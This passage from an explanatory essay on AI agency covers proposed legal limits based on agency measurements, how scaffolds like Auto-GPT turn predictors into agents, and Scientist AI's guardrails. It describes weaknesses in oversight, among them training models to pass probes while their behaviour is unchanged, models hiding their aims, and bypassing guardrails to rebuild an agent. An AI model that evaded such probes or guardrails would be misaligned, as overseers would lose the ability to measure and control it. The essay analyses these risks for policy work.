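If the sliders worked, governments could use the same measurements in law. Boddy and Joseph suggest mandatory tests before release, lower limits for sensitive uses and higher insurance premiums for more agentic systems. They also propose an absolute ceiling above which nobody could develop or deploy a system.

A cap on the model alone would be easy to get around, because a simple loop can supply the persistence the model lacks. So the law would have to cover the whole system, including its scaffold. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, could also remove the slider. And if developers trained their models to pass the probe, its reading might fall while the models' behaviour stayed the same. Boddy and Joseph argue that probes are harder to deceive than checks on a model's output. That may be true when a model hides its aims,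 but it is less reassuring when a company can train the model to pass the probe.

### How easily a tool becomes an agent

A tool's low agency may not last once people can build software around it. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a developer published Auto-GPT, a free program that ran the model in a loop with access to the web and files. Turning the model into an agent took little work, but the agent was poor and often repeated the same steps. Even with better software, GPT-4 could manage only tasks that take people a few minutes.

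Writing the loop that turns a predictor into an agent is easy, but giving the model the skill to use it well took developers years of further training. A predictor much stronger than GPT-4 might already have most of that skill, because it would know what a competent person does when something goes wrong.

Suppose a job has 20 steps with ten possible actions at each. There are 10^20 complete plans, far too many to compare. But at each step, someone could use the predictor to estimate how likely an expert who finished the job would be to take each of the ten actions. That takes only 200 estimates, and a loop could carry out the most likely action before moving to the next step. If the predictor were accurate, this would make a fairly good agent without any training in agency.

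Scientist AI could be turned into an agent too. Bengio and colleagues argue that, in principle, anyone could recover ordinary next-word predictions from a good Predictor. They argue this to show that the design loses no knowledge, but it also means that someone with unrestricted access could rebuild a language model and turn it into an agent in the usual way. The guardrail could block the necessary questions only if users couldn't bypass it.

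LawZero's first planned product will be part of agentic systems, since it will approve or block other models' actions. Bengio and colleagues note that such a system may be agentic even though the Predictor is not. The system's safety would then depend on the agent and the surrounding software, which their theorem does not cover.

Converting a tool into an agent doesn't raise the frontier, because people could still build the tool, but it does affect how long a deployed system stays near the frontier. If agents are more useful, as Gwern argues, many users will want to add the loop. The frontier could then have a flat region for models, but the systems people run might not stay there.

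### What a flat region needs

A flat region is most likely for tasks that end in an answer, such as a proof, a forecast or a design. The necessary knowledge must also already exist, or people or simple programs must be able to gather it. Protein structure prediction met this condition because experimenters had spent decades determining structures. Predicting the effects of a new class of drug might not. In that case, an AI system that chose its own experiments could have an advantage that other systems couldn't match through reasoning alone.

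The human work must also stay roughly constant as tasks get harder. If a tool needs ten minutes of a person's time for an easy design and six months for a hard one, the person is supplying more of the agency for the hard one. If every task were limited to ten minutes of human time, the frontier would rise. Fixed programs can take over some of the human work without much unrequested action or coherence, but the system as a whole will then have more task autonomy. The region is therefore more likely to be flat for unrequested action and coherence than for task autonomy.

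A model will stay low in agency when given tools only if the training that makes it capable does not also make it persistent or inclined to overstep its instructions. Scientist AI is designed to meet this condition, while ordinary reasoning models may or may not meet it.

A highly capable system with little agency will stay that way after deployment only if someone controls who can add memory, tools and a loop that runs it repeatedly. A developer can do this fairly well while the model runs on the developer's own computers, by limiting queries and watching for automated use. The developer loses that control once anyone can download the model.
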